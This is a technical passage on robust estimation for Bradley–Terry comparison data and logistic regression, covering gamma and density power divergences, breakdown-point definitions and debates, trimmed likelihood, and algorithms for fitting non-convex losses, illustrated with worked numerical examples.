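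Kawashima and Fujisawa (2016) used the whole-sample version of the γ-divergence in *Robust and Sparse Regression via γ-divergence*. They showed that it can tolerate uneven contamination in models such as linear regression with constant noise, where the normalising term is the same for every observation. In Bradley–Terry data this term depends on how lopsided the pairing is, so their result does not apply.

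The contamination in the running example is uneven because all the flips are in games against the weak opponent. At γ = 1, the fitted ratio A/N is 0.90, but it should be 1 for the clean even games and about 0.85 for the corrupted games. The next table also includes a harder case with 30 flips, which leaves the item with 65 recorded wins over the weak opponent. In that case, maximum likelihood gives −1.00.

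| Estimator | 15 flips, parameter 0.5 | 15 flips, parameter 1 | 30 flips, parameter 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density power | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.27 |
| Gamma, whole sample | −0.22 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| Gamma, each comparison | −0.19 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

Kawashima and Fujisawa's simulation shows a larger difference. They fitted a logistic regression to samples of 1,000 observations with five features. The outliers had outcome 0 and features centred on (20, 0, 20, 0, 0), where the true model gives outcome 1 log-odds of about 40. The table shows the mean squared error of the coefficients over 100 samples.

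| Share of outliers | Each observation, γ = 0.5 | Whole sample, γ = 0.5 | Each observation, γ = 1 | Whole sample, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| 20% | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.110 |
| 30% | 0.026 | 0.047 | 0.028 | 0.282 |
| 40% | 0.051 | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.648 |

The paper's text reports smaller errors for the whole-sample version, but its figures and theory support normalising each observation. The outliers were also extremely improbable, as unlikely as a loss in the Bradley–Terry model by a favourite with a 40-point lead.

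### How improbable is a flipped comparison?

If the favourite's true probability of winning is 0.99, a flipped win has probability 0.01 under the model. At γ = 1, this flip changes the total pull by only 1.4% as much as a flip in an even game, so the estimator nearly ignores it. In a 60–40 pairing, a flipped win has probability 0.4 and 91% of the effect of a flip in an even game. Such a flip can't be recognised as an error from the result alone, and the assumption behind the split fails.

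If all fifteen flips in the running example occur in the even games instead, the gamma estimate is −0.56 at γ = 0.5 and −0.59 at γ = 1. Like the earlier estimators, the gamma estimator does worse than maximum likelihood here.

Even in lopsided pairings, the estimator can resist flipped results only if they are improbable both at the true scores and at the other scores that the fit might choose. Suppose the only data are the 80–20 record against the weak opponent, where the item should win about 95 games. At γ = 1, moving the fitted winning probability from 0.95 to 0.80 lowers the clean games' contribution to the fit by 0.015 per game but raises the flips' contribution by 0.030. The estimator therefore fits the corrupted record, as the earlier consistent estimators also do with a single pairing.

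Random flips also don't fit the assumption neatly. Hung and colleagues show that mislabelling is a mixture of the true model and a second distribution. If either result flips with probability η, the mixture replaces a share 2η of the results with fair coin tosses. Half of those tosses favour the stronger item, so they are not improbable. The mismatch does little harm in a very lopsided pairing, because B stays close to η as the score changes, and a constant cannot move the minimum.

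Hung and colleagues conclude from this that a large γ gives consistent estimates whenever the two flip rates are equal, whatever those rates are. They reason that B approaches a constant as γ grows. But the clean part of the objective also flattens, so B can still move the minimum.

One can check this in a single pairing, where every γ fits the recorded share of wins exactly. With 10% random flips, a 60–40 pairing has an expected record of 58–42, and the fitted score gap is 0.32 instead of 0.41. In close pairings, random flips at rate η multiply the gap by about 1 − 2η.

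The problem remains even with unlimited comparisons. Suppose eleven items have scores 0.4 apart, judges compare every pair equally often, and 10% of the results are flipped at random. As γ grows, the fit depends mostly on neighbouring pairs, and each of their fitted gaps approaches 0.32. The fitted gap between the top and bottom items then approaches 3.2 instead of 4. The ranking is correct, but the predicted probabilities are too close to 50%. If the flips in close pairings favour particular items, the ranking can also be wrong.

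### Simulations and the Pima data

Hung and colleagues tested the estimator on feature vectors drawn from the Pima data, a medical dataset on women of Pima heritage. Each of 500 simulated samples had 500 observations and eight standardised features, with outcomes generated from a known logistic model. In one setting, they flipped 5% of the outcomes in one class and 10% in the other. In another, the flip rate was the same for both classes and rose from 5% to 10% as the true probability of outcome 1 increased.

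At γ = 2, three coefficients with true values 1, −1 and 1 averaged 1.01, −1.00 and 1.01 in the first setting and 1.00, −1.00 and 0.98 in the second. Their standard deviations were about 0.3, and the estimated standard errors were similar. One coefficient with a true value of 0 averaged −0.13 when the two classes had different flip rates.

These averages look almost unbiased, but they probably overstate how well the method removes the effect of flips. For 7.5% random flips and normally distributed margins with variance 3, a large-sample calculation gives coefficients that are nearly a fifth too small in absolute value at γ = 2. Logistic regression tends to exaggerate coefficients in small samples, which may have cancelled this shrinkage.

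A second set of simulations measured how often the fitted models predicted the true class in clean test data. It included the two settings above and two in which flip rates depended on both the features and the true class, with the flipping parameter rising from 5% to 50%. At low flip rates, a model that assumes one constant flip rate was the most accurate, and the gamma estimator was nearly as accurate. At high flip rates, the gamma estimator was the most accurate in all four settings.

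It even beat a density power estimator whose α the researchers had tuned on clean data, over a range from 0.5 to 2.5. The weights help explain this. The average γ that their selection rule chose from the contaminated data ranged from about 1.3 to 2.5. At these values, the gamma estimator discounts improbable results much faster than any density power estimator can. The test also suited a large γ, because shrinking all the coefficients by the same factor does not change which class is more probable.

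Hung and colleagues then applied the method to the actual Pima data, in which the outcome is diabetes. Ordinary logistic regression gave four significant or nearly significant predictors: the number of pregnancies, glucose concentration, body mass index and a measure of family history. The gamma estimator gave the same four, but blood pressure and insulin were also significant, and skin-fold thickness was nearly so. Its confidence intervals were generally wider, as expected from its lower efficiency.

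They also used the fitted weights to look for wrong labels. For each woman, they simulated new labels from the fitted model and flagged her recorded label if fewer than 1% of the simulated weights were as small as the observed one. With the coefficients held fixed, this amounts to flagging labels with a fitted probability below 1%. They then fitted a second regression to predict the flags from the features. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a flagged case above an unflagged one, was 0.925 among women whose corrected label was diabetic and 0.713 among the others. In the diabetic group, body mass index and family history were significant predictors of a flag.

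The researchers treat these features as possible causes of mislabelling, but the features helped determine which labels looked improbable, so some association was inevitable. They had no independent diagnoses to check the flags against. Applied to comparisons, the same rule would flag every loss by a favourite with more than a 99% chance of winning, including genuine upsets, and would miss every flipped result in a close pairing.

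## What breakdown means for comparison data

An influence function describes the effect of a little contamination. The breakdown point measures how much contamination an estimator can take before its result becomes useless. In the usual definition, which Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, trace to Frank Hampel's 1968 thesis and later work by David Donoho and Peter Huber, "useless" means infinitely far from the original estimate:

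breakdown point = k/n, where k is the smallest number of the n observations that someone must change to be able to move the estimate arbitrarily far.

A single huge measurement can move the mean of n measurements arbitrarily far, so the mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, compared with about 1/2 for the median.

This definition works badly for Bradley–Terry scores. An undefeated item gets an infinite score even when the data are clean, and wrong results often pull scores together instead of pushing them apart. In the running example, fifteen flips moved the score by half a point, which is a serious error but doesn't count as breakdown because the shift is finite.

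### Outliers shrink the coefficients

Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) proved in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression* that adding extreme outliers to a dataset cannot send the maximum-likelihood estimate in logistic regression to infinity. Künsch and colleagues had claimed that it could.

If n clean observations give finite maximum-likelihood coefficients, adding m outliers cannot make the coefficients arbitrarily large, wherever the outliers lie. With all coefficients at zero, every observation has a fitted probability of 1/2, so the total log loss is (n + m) log 2. Since the clean data have a finite fit, no direction separates the two outcomes perfectly. In every direction, at least one clean observation therefore lies on the wrong side by at least some distance s > 0 that depends only on the clean data. If the coefficients have length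 L, that observation has a margin of −Ls or lower and alone adds more than Ls to the loss. Once L reaches (n + m) log 2 / s, the total loss is higher than with all coefficients at zero, so the maximum-likelihood coefficients must be shorter than that.

Outliers can instead shrink the slopes to zero. With d features, 2d outliers are enough: two for each feature, at the same point far out along its axis, with opposite outcomes. A confident prediction at any of these points would be badly wrong for one of the two outliers, so the fit must predict close to 50% at all d points. A large intercept could cancel the slopes there, but it would misfit many of the clean observations. As the points move outwards, the slopes must therefore approach zero. The required share of outliers is at most 2d/(n + 2d), which approaches zero as the number of clean observations, n, grows.

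Croux and colleagues therefore count an estimator as broken if added data can send its slopes either to infinity or to zero. They warn that slopes shrinking to zero are harder to notice, because the standard errors don't grow very large. They tested this shrinkage on 39 observations of whether blood vessels in the skin constricted after a breath, with the breath's volume and rate as features. The original slopes were 5.2 and 4.6. Adding one observation and moving it steadily further in the wrong direction drove both towards zero, and the share of correctly classified observations fell close to 50%.

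Reward models have the same problem, without an intercept to complicate it. For example, we can fit a reward with one feature to 100 clean pairs, all with a feature gap of 1, in which the answer with the higher feature value wins 73 times. The fitted coefficient is 0.99. We then add one pair in which the answer with the lower value wins.

| Feature gap of the added pair | Fitted coefficient |
|---|---|
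| No added pair | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 46 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.012 |

When the gap exceeds 46, the coefficient turns negative and the model ranks every set of answers in reverse. As the gap grows further, the coefficient stays bounded and returns towards zero from below.

### Infinite scores in the plain model

The shrinking argument depends on observations arbitrarily far out, which plain Bradley–Terry data cannot contain because every comparison vector has length √2. Maximum likelihood gives equal scores exactly when every item has as many wins as losses, so an attacker who wants to make all the scores equal has to cancel every surplus of wins. Each added comparison can reduce only one item's surplus by one, so the attacker must add as many comparisons as the surpluses total. If A has beaten B in 60 of 100 games, this takes 20 added wins for B. With ten times as many games in the same proportions,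 it takes 200, so the required share of added comparisons doesn't vanish as the data grow, whereas in logistic regression it does.

Adding comparisons can't make finite scores infinite either. Finite scores require chains of wins in both directions between every pair of items, and a new result never removes a chain.

Replacing comparisons is different because it can cut the chains. Croux and colleagues cite a theorem of Andreas Christmann (1994) on the number of observations that must be replaced to send a logistic regression estimate to infinity. This number depends only on the data and is the same for every sensible estimator, robust or not. In the Bradley–Terry model, it is the smallest number of wins by one group of items over the other, across all ways of splitting the items into two groups. Reversing those results leaves one group undefeated by the other.

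This makes the replacement version useless for comparing estimators, and even correcting an error can count as breakdown. In the earlier example, an item won all 20 games but had one win recorded as a loss. Correcting that record, the only error in the data, sends the item's score from 2.9 to infinity, which is breakdown by the usual definition.

### The dispute over the definition

Davies and Gather argue that breakdown points have been useful mainly in problems with a particular kind of symmetry. For example, if every measurement in a sample rises by 10, a reasonable estimate of its centre also rises by 10. If half of the sample is moved far to the right, the same data could also have come from shifting the whole sample to the right and then moving the other half back. No estimate can be close to both the original centre and the shifted one, so no estimator with this symmetry can have a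 breakdown point above about 1/2. The median's breakdown point is impressive because it reaches that limit.

Logistic regression has symmetries too, but they don't produce such a limit. Exchanging the two outcomes reverses the signs of the coefficients, and rescaling the features rescales the coefficients to match. Coefficients of zero stay at zero under these changes, so an estimator that ignores the data and always returns zero respects every symmetry and has a breakdown point of 1. The same holds for Bradley–Terry scores, where an estimator that always gives all items equal scores respects both relabeling the items and reversing every result.

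As an alternative to a constant estimator, Davies and Gather offer one that minimizes squared error on the probabilities plus a small penalty on the squared margins. With k features in general position, its breakdown point is 1 − k/n, which is due entirely to the penalty. The objective is at most a fixed value when all coefficients are zero, so the penalty rules out very large margins on any clean observations that remain, and k + 1 of those are enough to keep the coefficients bounded.

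A Gaussian prior has the same effect on Bradley–Terry scores. If its variance is τ², the sum of the squared fitted scores is at most 2τ²n log 2, even if someone replaces all n results. Maximum likelihood with this prior therefore has a breakdown point of 1 under the usual definition. Yet such a prior hardly helped against the fifteen flips in the running example.

Genton and Lucas (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, responded that an estimator has broken down when it no longer carries information about the clean data, whatever value it takes. Their main example is a time series in which each value depends on the previous one. One enormous outlier drives the least-squares estimate of that dependence to zero, the middle of its range, and most people would call the estimate useless. Genton and Lucas propose checking whether the estimate can still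 vary with the clean data once the outliers are extreme. By this test, the constant estimator has a breakdown point of 0.

Davies and Gather replied in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) that an uninformative value can still be a good estimate. They imagine a law that makes German insurance companies use a fixed life expectancy for men. The companies would notice a fixed value of 75 but survive it, whereas a value of 65 would ruin them. On this view, an estimate should be judged by how far it is from the truth. They also point out that adding a tiny data-dependent term to an estimator can raise its breakdown point under the rival definition from 1/n to 1.

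In another reply, Hampel (2005) recalled that his original definition did not mention symmetry, and that he had correlation coefficients in mind, which lack this kind of symmetry. He would adapt the definition to each problem. He wanted to know how far one can trust predictions from an influence function, and his rule of thumb is that they are very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. Rousseeuw (2005) agreed with Davies and Gather that a meaningful upper limit requires symmetry.

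He (2005) asked readers to follow the spirit of the definition of breakdown rather than its letter. He noted that capping any estimate at ±n keeps it finite, so he suspects the idea is being misused when someone claims a breakdown point of 1. He agreed with Davies and Gather that zero has no special role for an estimator, but it often has one for a statistical test. A classifier has arguably broken down once it does no better than guessing.

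He's approach seems the most useful for comparisons because it starts from what the scores are for. If someone needs a ranking, equal scores for all items are useless and reversed scores are worse, even when every score is close to its true value. Davies and Gather allow for this approach. Prompted by an example of Tyler's, they accept that one might reasonably define breakdown by how the old and new estimates are related, without singling out special values such as zero or infinity.

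### Breakdown of a ranking

*Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (Werner, 2021) defines an order-inversion breakdown point for models that rank items by a linear function of their features. It is the smallest share of the data that someone must alter to be able to reverse the sign of every nonzero coefficient, which can reverse the whole ranking. Werner argues that an inverted ranking is worse than a random one. He also proves that penalised coefficients stay finite under any contamination, so models with such coefficients never break down under the usual definition. In the one-feature reward example, adding one pair with a gap above 46 causes an order inversion under maximum likelihood.

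A ranking can also be badly wrong without being fully reversed. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, therefore replace the single breakdown point with a breakdown function:

ε*(δ) = the smallest share of the data whose corruption can move the ranking by a distance of at least δ.

A common distance is the share of item pairs whose order differs between two rankings, so δ = 0 means the rankings are the same and δ = 1 means one is the reverse of the other. Since no ranking can be infinitely far from another, no single δ is a natural threshold for breakdown, and one has to look at the whole function.

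Goibert and colleagues study full rankings instead of pairwise results. They examine the Kemeny median, the ranking with the smallest average distance to all the recorded ones. In one example with four items, corrupting less than 5% of the data reverses the order of more than half of the item pairs in the median. If nearly all the voters agree, an attacker must corrupt a large share of the rankings to change the median. A small share is enough to swap two neighbouring items, but not to change much else, when the voters are split between two rankings that differ only in the order of those items. Goibert and colleagues suggest reporting such items as tied, which leaves an attacker fewer pairs to reverse.

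The function carries over to Bradley–Terry data if we count corrupted comparisons. Suppose A beat B in 60 of 100 games, and only these games link the two. Flipping ten of A's wins makes the record 50–50, and flipping an eleventh puts B ahead 51 to 49. Any estimator that follows the majority then ranks B above A. This includes maximum likelihood and all the consistent estimators described above, because without a loop of comparisons they reproduce the observed share of wins. An estimator that still ranked A above B would also do so if B had won 51 games without any corruption.

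Infinite scores and reversed orders give opposite impressions of which records are fragile.

| A's record against B | Flips that make the score gap infinite | Flips that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 49 | 2 |
| 60–40 | 40 | 11 |
| 95–5 | 5 | 46 |

By the usual definition, the 95–5 record is the least robust of the three. Five flips make the score gap infinite, but they only raise A's estimated chance of winning from 95% to 100%. Flipping two results in the 51–49 record changes who comes first, though it hardly changes any probability. The same happened on a larger scale in the Chatbot Arena data, where two votes, 0.0035% of the total, decided first place.

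Comparisons with other items can make the order of A and B harder to reverse. Suppose an item C plays 100 games against each of them, losing 60–40 to A and splitting 50–50 with B. Maximum likelihood now ranks the three items by their total wins, and an attacker who can flip only the A–B games needs 16 flips to put B above A, up from 11, though that is only 5.3% of all 300 games. The gamma-divergence estimator at γ = 1 does slightly worse here. Fifteen flips produce an exact tie under maximum likelihood but reverse the order under the gamma estimator, because it gives a little less weight to the games against C, whose fitted odds are less even than those of the A–B games when A and B tie.

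### Results for trimmed likelihood

Breakdown theorems for trimmed likelihood mostly concern infinite estimates, and they need grouped data. Vandev and Neykov, in *About Regression Estimators with High Breakdown Point*, study logistic regression in which each observation is a whole group of trials with the same features. In Bradley–Terry terms, a group is the full record of one pairing. If there are m groups and the estimator keeps the k that fit best, its breakdown point is (m − k)/m, so it tolerates as many corrupted groups as it leaves out. The theorem has several conditions:

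- Every group must contain both outcomes.
- With p coefficients, any p of the feature vectors must be linearly independent.
- There must be at least 3(p + 1) groups, and k must lie between (m + p + 1)/2 and m − p − 1.

At the lower limit for k, the breakdown point is a little under one half. The proof uses the fact that the likelihood of a mixed record, one with both wins and losses, goes to 0 as its fitted probability approaches 0 or 1. At least p + 1 of the k groups that the estimator keeps must be clean, and these are enough to keep every coefficient bounded.

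A single comparison has only one outcome, so it never meets the first condition, and Vandev and Neykov explicitly exclude such data. The exclusion matters in practice because Čížek's work on trimming showed that leaving out single results can make the estimate infinite even when no data are corrupted.

Plain Bradley–Terry data also can't satisfy the independence condition with as many pairings as the theorem requires. With N items and one score fixed, p is N − 1, so the theorem needs at least 3N pairings. That many pairings always contain a loop of at most N − 1 items, and the vectors around a loop are linearly dependent. For example, the vector for A against C is the sum of the vectors for A against B and B against C. A later result partly solves this problem. Müller and Schäfer report in *Designs with High Breakdown Point in Nonlinear Models* that Christine Müller and Neyko Neykov (2003)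 replaced linear independence with a more general quantity, the size of the largest part of the design that does not determine the parameters. In a review of this work, Neykov and Müller confirm that the breakdown point in generalised linear models depends on this quantity and on the share trimmed.

A set of pairings fails to determine the scores when it leaves the comparison graph disconnected, so Vandev and Neykov's argument applies directly. Suppose every pairing has a mixed record, the estimator leaves out r of the m pairings, and an attacker corrupts r others. At least m − 2r clean pairings remain in the fit, and the scores stay finite if these always connect all the items. The estimator therefore tolerates r corrupted pairings as long as removing any 2r pairings leaves the graph connected.

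In a tournament of 11 items where every item meets every other, there are 55 pairings, and removing the ten that involve one item disconnects it from the rest. Trimming four pairings protects the scores against any four corrupted ones, or 7% of the total, but trimming five doesn't protect them against five. An attacker can make one item win every game in five of its ten pairings, and the estimator can then drop the other five, leaving the item undefeated in the remaining data. In larger tournaments, the tolerable share falls roughly as one over the number of items, because the attacker needs to control only half of one item's pairings.

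### Results for redescending estimators

Vandev and Neykov state that several bounded-influence estimators for binary regression, including that of Künsch and colleagues, have breakdown points of at most 1/(p + 1), where p is the number of features. Croux and colleagues note that the breakdown points of most other estimators are much harder to compute than that of maximum likelihood and depend heavily on the sample. Davies and Gather's value of 1 − k/n applies to a redescending loss, squared error on the probabilities, but as the role of the penalty showed, this value is a poor measure of how well that loss resists errors.

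A bounded loss gives some protection by itself. In the earlier reward model, 73 of the 100 clean pairs favour the higher feature value. If it is fitted by squared error, the clean pairs contribute 19.7 to the loss at the best coefficient and at least 25 at any coefficient of zero or below. Each added pair contributes at most 1, whatever its features, so five added pairs can't make a reversed ranking the best fit, even with unlimited feature gaps. Six can if their gaps are large enough, whereas one was enough under maximum likelihood.

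This guarantee applies only at the lowest point of the loss, and a fitting program may stop elsewhere. It also depends on how one-sided the clean data are. For the plain 60–40 record, squared error is only 1 higher at equal scores than at the best fit, so the same argument can't rule out a tie after just one added game. A tie actually takes 20 added games, as it does under maximum likelihood.

In their rejoinder, Davies and Gather mention that redescending estimators of a sample's centre can survive 99% contamination under suitable conditions. Such an estimator can pick out a small, tight cluster of good measurements only if the bad ones don't form a similar cluster elsewhere. Flipped comparisons between two items can't be told apart from good ones in this way. After eleven flips, A's 60–40 lead becomes a 49–51 record, which two nearly equal items could also produce without any flips.

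## Computing the estimates

Maximum likelihood and Huber's cap are easy to compute because their losses are convex, meaning that a result's pull on the scores never weakens as the result becomes less probable. Each margin is a difference between two scores, so the total loss is also convex in the scores, and a program that keeps lowering the loss cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

A bounded loss cannot be convex unless it is constant. If a convex loss slopes downwards at some margin, its tangent there rises without limit as the margin becomes more negative. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so the loss must also rise without limit. The density power and gamma losses are bounded and therefore not convex, so the estimates a program returns can depend on its starting values.

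### Flat regions and local minima

Suppose an item with true score 0 has won 50 of 100 games against opponents of known score 0, but the program starts its score at −6. Each of its wins has a margin of −6 and a fitted probability of 0.0025. At α = 0.5, the density power weight of every game is 0.05, compared with 0.71 for an even game, so the wins that should raise the score have little effect. At α = 1, the weight is only 0.005. Only one score fits a single record, so there is no false solution here, but the program may take a long time to reach the correct one.

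False solutions can appear when records disagree. Suppose the same item also plays an opponent of known score 6. Its true chance of winning each of these games is 0.25%, but someone has falsely recorded 30% of them as wins. The table shows the fit at α = 1, which minimizes squared error on the probabilities, for two sizes of this false record.

| | 30 wins in 100 games | 75 wins in 250 games |
|---|---|---|
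| Maximum-likelihood score | 1.33 | 3.89 |
| Solution near the true score (total squared error) | 0.01 (54.9) | 0.03 (99.6) |
| Other solution (total squared error) | 5.08 (70.4) | 5.13 (101.9) |
| Starting scores that lead to the other solution | above 3.39 | above 2.78 |

In both cases the better solution has the lower loss. A downhill search from the maximum-likelihood score finds it with 100 false-record games but not with 250.

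### Reweighted fitting

The simplest algorithm uses the fact that a consistent estimator only changes how much each pairing counts:

1. Start from some scores and compute each pairing's weight w(p_ij).
2. Hold the weights fixed and fit the scores by maximum likelihood, counting every game in a pairing w(p_ij) times.
3. Recompute the weights and repeat until the scores stop changing.

Step 2 is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with fractional counts. Hunter gives a closed-form update for it and notes that it also works when the counts are not whole numbers. If v_ij is i's weighted number of wins over j, the update is

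e^(θᵢ) ← Σ_j v_ij / Σ_j [(v_ij + v_ji) / (e^(θᵢ) + e^(θⱼ))],

with the old scores on the right. One pass costs time proportional to the number of pairings with at least one game. A cyclic version uses each new score as soon as it is available. Hunter proves that both versions converge to the maximum-likelihood scores from any start, provided that chains of wins connect every item to every other. Positive weights never remove a win from the graph, so if the original data meet this condition, every reweighted fit does too.

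In the running example, 15 false losses lower the maximum-likelihood score to −0.506. Reweighting at α = 1 gives −0.174, −0.125 and −0.119 in its first three rounds, and the third value agrees with the final estimate to two decimal places.

Hunter's guarantee applies only to the fit within each round. At the current scores, the slopes of the weighted log loss and the robust loss differ only by a constant factor. Because the weighted log loss is convex, moving toward its minimum initially lowers the robust loss too. The full move can still overshoot, but halving it until the robust loss falls prevents this.

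### Replacing the loss with a simpler bound

Majorise-minimise algorithms never increase the loss. In each round they replace the loss with a simpler function that equals it at the current scores and is at least as large everywhere else. Scores that lower this simpler function must therefore lower the loss too.

Chi and Scott do this for α = 1. The curvature of the squared error (1 − q)² with respect to the margin never exceeds 0.154, so a parabola with that curvature lies above the loss. (The last formula in their proof gives 0.091, which is too small and seems to be a misprint, since the line before it gives 0.154.) For Bradley–Terry scores, minimising the resulting bound gives

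θ ← θ + L⁻¹g / 0.154, with gᵢ = Σ_j 2p_ij(1 − p_ij)(wins_ij − n_ij·p_ij).

The matrix L is the Laplacian of the comparison graph. Its diagonal holds each item's number of games, and each off-diagonal entry (i, j) is minus the number of games between i and j. The program omits the row and column of the item whose score is fixed. Because L never changes, the program needs to factorise it only once. For N items and a dense graph, the factorisation takes on the order of N³ operations, and each later round takes on the order of N².

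The method is reliable but slow in flat regions. For the item that started at −6 with an even record, the first round moves the score by 0.016, and it takes about 70 rounds to come within 0.02 of the answer. With the log loss, the same kind of step takes four rounds. A program that stopped as soon as a step was shorter than 0.02 would stop after the first round, with the score still near −6.

Chi and Scott prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point, where the slope is zero, if one adds a ridge penalty, which grows with the squared size of the coefficients. The proof assumes that there are finitely many stationary points. Without a penalty the guarantee fails, because a bounded loss may have no minimum at finite coefficients. They do not establish how fast the algorithm converges.

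For the gamma-divergence, Kawashima and Fujisawa obtained a bound from Jensen's inequality, and Kawashima and Fujisawa (2018), in *Robust and Sparse Regression in GLM by Stochastic Optimization*, give it in the form that normalises each observation separately. It becomes especially simple for Bradley–Terry scores. The gamma loss of a comparison is −a, where a = σ((1 + γ)m)^(γ/(1+γ)). Minimising the sum of these losses is the same as minimising minus the logarithm of the sum of the a's. Jensen's inequality bounds that logarithm, and apart from constants the bound is

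−Σ a_old · log σ((1 + γ)m),

where a_old is the value of a at the current scores. This is a weighted log loss with every score multiplied by 1 + γ. Each round therefore has three steps:

1. Give every recorded result the weight a_old.
2. Fit ordinary Bradley–Terry scores to the weighted results by maximum likelihood.
3. Divide the fitted scores by 1 + γ.

These weights depend on who won, unlike those in reweighted fitting, but the division in the last step removes the resulting bias. Suppose a favourite has a 90–10 record and the current scores fit it exactly. At γ = 1, its wins have weight 0.994 and its losses 0.110, so the weighted record is 89.4 to 1.10, or 81 to 1. The fitted gap is log 81, and halving it gives the correct gap, log 9.

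The loss cannot rise from one round to the next. A single pass of Hunter's update per round is enough, because a round doesn't need to find the exact minimum of the bound. However, convergence is slow. Near the solution, if the data fit the model, each round multiplies the remaining error by γ/(1 + γ), which is a half at γ = 1 and two thirds at γ = 2. The running example follows this pattern, moving from −0.51 to −0.29 and then −0.18 on its way to −0.05. Reweighted fitting with the gamma weight function is usually faster but needs the check for overshooting.

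The version with one normalising term for the whole sample does not reduce to Bradley–Terry fits in this way. Its bound contains a weighted log loss plus the logarithm of an average over all comparisons, and the second term is not convex in the scores. This is another reason to normalise each comparison separately.

### Stochastic gradient methods

With many millions of comparisons, even one pass over the data per round may be too slow. A stochastic gradient method instead updates the scores after each small random batch. Each comparison in the batch raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the step size times the comparison's pull. With the gamma pull at γ = 0, this is the Elo update from chess ratings, in which the winner gains more for a less expected win. Each comparison changes only two scores, so the time to process a batch doesn't depend on the number of items.

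The usual theory for such methods assumes a convex loss and applies to the average of the scores over the whole run. If the loss has several local minima, that average may lie between them and fit poorly. The 2018 paper therefore uses a method by Ghadimi and colleagues that draws the stopping time at random before the run begins. The result of a single random stop varies a lot, so a two-phase version saves the scores at several random times, tests each set on a further sample, and keeps the set that one more step would change least. Again, the result is only guaranteed to be close to a stationary point.

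This test can fail in a flat region. For the item with the even record, at γ = 1, chance alone makes the average slope in a sample of 1,000 games about 0.01 at the true score of 0, but only about 0.001 at −6. If a run started at −6, the test would therefore select scores that had hardly moved. Comparing the candidates' losses on the further sample avoids this problem.

### Choosing where to start

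The maximum-likelihood scores are the natural starting point because they do not depend on a starting value and seldom place an item far from all of its evidence. They can still fail when the corrupted record is large, as the table above shows.

Raising α or γ gradually, and starting each fit from the previous solution, keeps the program out of flat regions, but it doesn't help in the 250-game example. At the maximum-likelihood score of 3.89, the item has a fitted probability of 0.98 of beating the equal opponent and 0.11 of beating the strong one. The corrupted pairing, with the strong opponent, is less lopsided, so every positive α gives it more weight, and the score rises towards 5.13 however slowly α increases.

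Similarly, in a simulation with 500 features and 100 outliers, Chi and Scott started the robust fit with coefficients of 1 for the features that looked most relevant and 0 for the others, and reached a different local minimum from the one near the maximum-likelihood fit. When they made the penalty strong enough, this robust minimum disappeared and the fit jumped to one resembling maximum likelihood. They therefore recommend starting with a weak penalty and strengthening it, the reverse of the usual order. On their spinal data, changing the starting point made no difference.

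It is safer to run the fit from several starting points, such as equal scores, the maximum likelihood estimate and fits to random halves of the data, and keep the solution with the lowest loss. The losses must use the same α or γ, since different settings put them on different scales. With many items, a check that takes less computation is to move one item at a time across a range of scores while holding the others fixed. If the loss is lower at another score, one moves the item there and resumes the fit. This check finds the solution at 0.03 in the 250-game example. The solution with the lowest loss is not always the closest to the truth, as the trimming example with 30 games left out showed, but choosing it gives an answer that doesn't depend on the starting point.

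A ridge penalty keeps the scores finite and also helps in flat regions. At a score of −6, a Gaussian prior with variance 10 contributes a gradient of 0.6 towards zero, whereas the hundred even games contribute only 0.25 in total at α = 1. However, a penalty strong enough to remove every local minimum would shrink small score gaps too much, by about half, because it would have to cancel a squared-error curvature that can be as low as −0.120 per game, while the curvature in an even game averages at most +0.125.

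### When there is only one solution

With unlimited clean data, non-convexity creates no false solutions. Let p* and m* be the true probability and score gap for a pairing, and p and m the fitted ones. As one moves away from the true scores in a straight line, the slope of the expected loss is proportional to

Σ n_ij·w(p_ij)(p_ij − p*_ij)(m_ij − m*_ij).

The probability rises with the gap, so the last two factors always have the same sign and no term is negative. If the comparison graph is connected and all the weights are positive, the loss rises in every direction away from the true scores, which are the only stationary point. Any other local minima must therefore come from records that deviate from the model, through contamination or chance in small samples.

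Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016) prove in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* that squared error on logistic probabilities with d parameters very probably has only one local minimum within a ball of radius r once the sample exceeds a constant times d log d. Gradient descent then reaches that minimum at a geometric rate, so each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the error, and this fraction doesn't depend on d or the sample size. The true parameter vector must be no longer than r/3, and gradient descent must start within 2r/3 of that vector. The feature vectors must be independent draws with mean zero, have sub-Gaussian tails and vary in every direction.

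These conditions on the features resemble those in Awasthi and colleagues' theorem on trimming. A platform that pairs a fixed, small set of items at random can meet both sets of conditions, but tournament schedules and matchmaking based on earlier results cannot. The feature vectors vary in every direction if the comparison graph is connected and one score is fixed.

The theorem is less informative for large sets of items, because its constants depend on r and on how much the vectors vary in their least variable direction. When N items are paired at random, each appears in only a share 2/N of comparisons, so this variation shrinks as N grows, while the score vector usually gets longer. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that a few games per item, times a logarithmic factor, are enough. The variation is even smaller when the comparison graph has only a weak link between two groups of items.

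The theorem also assumes that every outcome follows the model. Mei and colleagues suggest that a bounded loss may resist outliers better, but their result for classification doesn't cover contaminated outcomes. The 250-game example, in which about a fifth of the results are false, has two local minima. More data in the same proportions would not remove either.

Another approach accepts several solutions as long as all of them are close to the target. Loh and Wainwright (2013), in *Regularized M-estimators with Nonconvexity*, prove that every stationary point lies within statistical error of the target under a condition called restricted strong convexity. In their simulation of logistic regression with a non-convex penalty, different starting points gave different solutions, all about equally close to the truth. But far from the target, the condition requires the loss to keep a minimum slope,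 apart from an allowance for sampling error. A redescending loss flattens out there, so it can meet the condition only within a limited range of scores. Their theory is also designed for problems in which most coefficients are zero, which is rarely true of Bradley–Terry scores.

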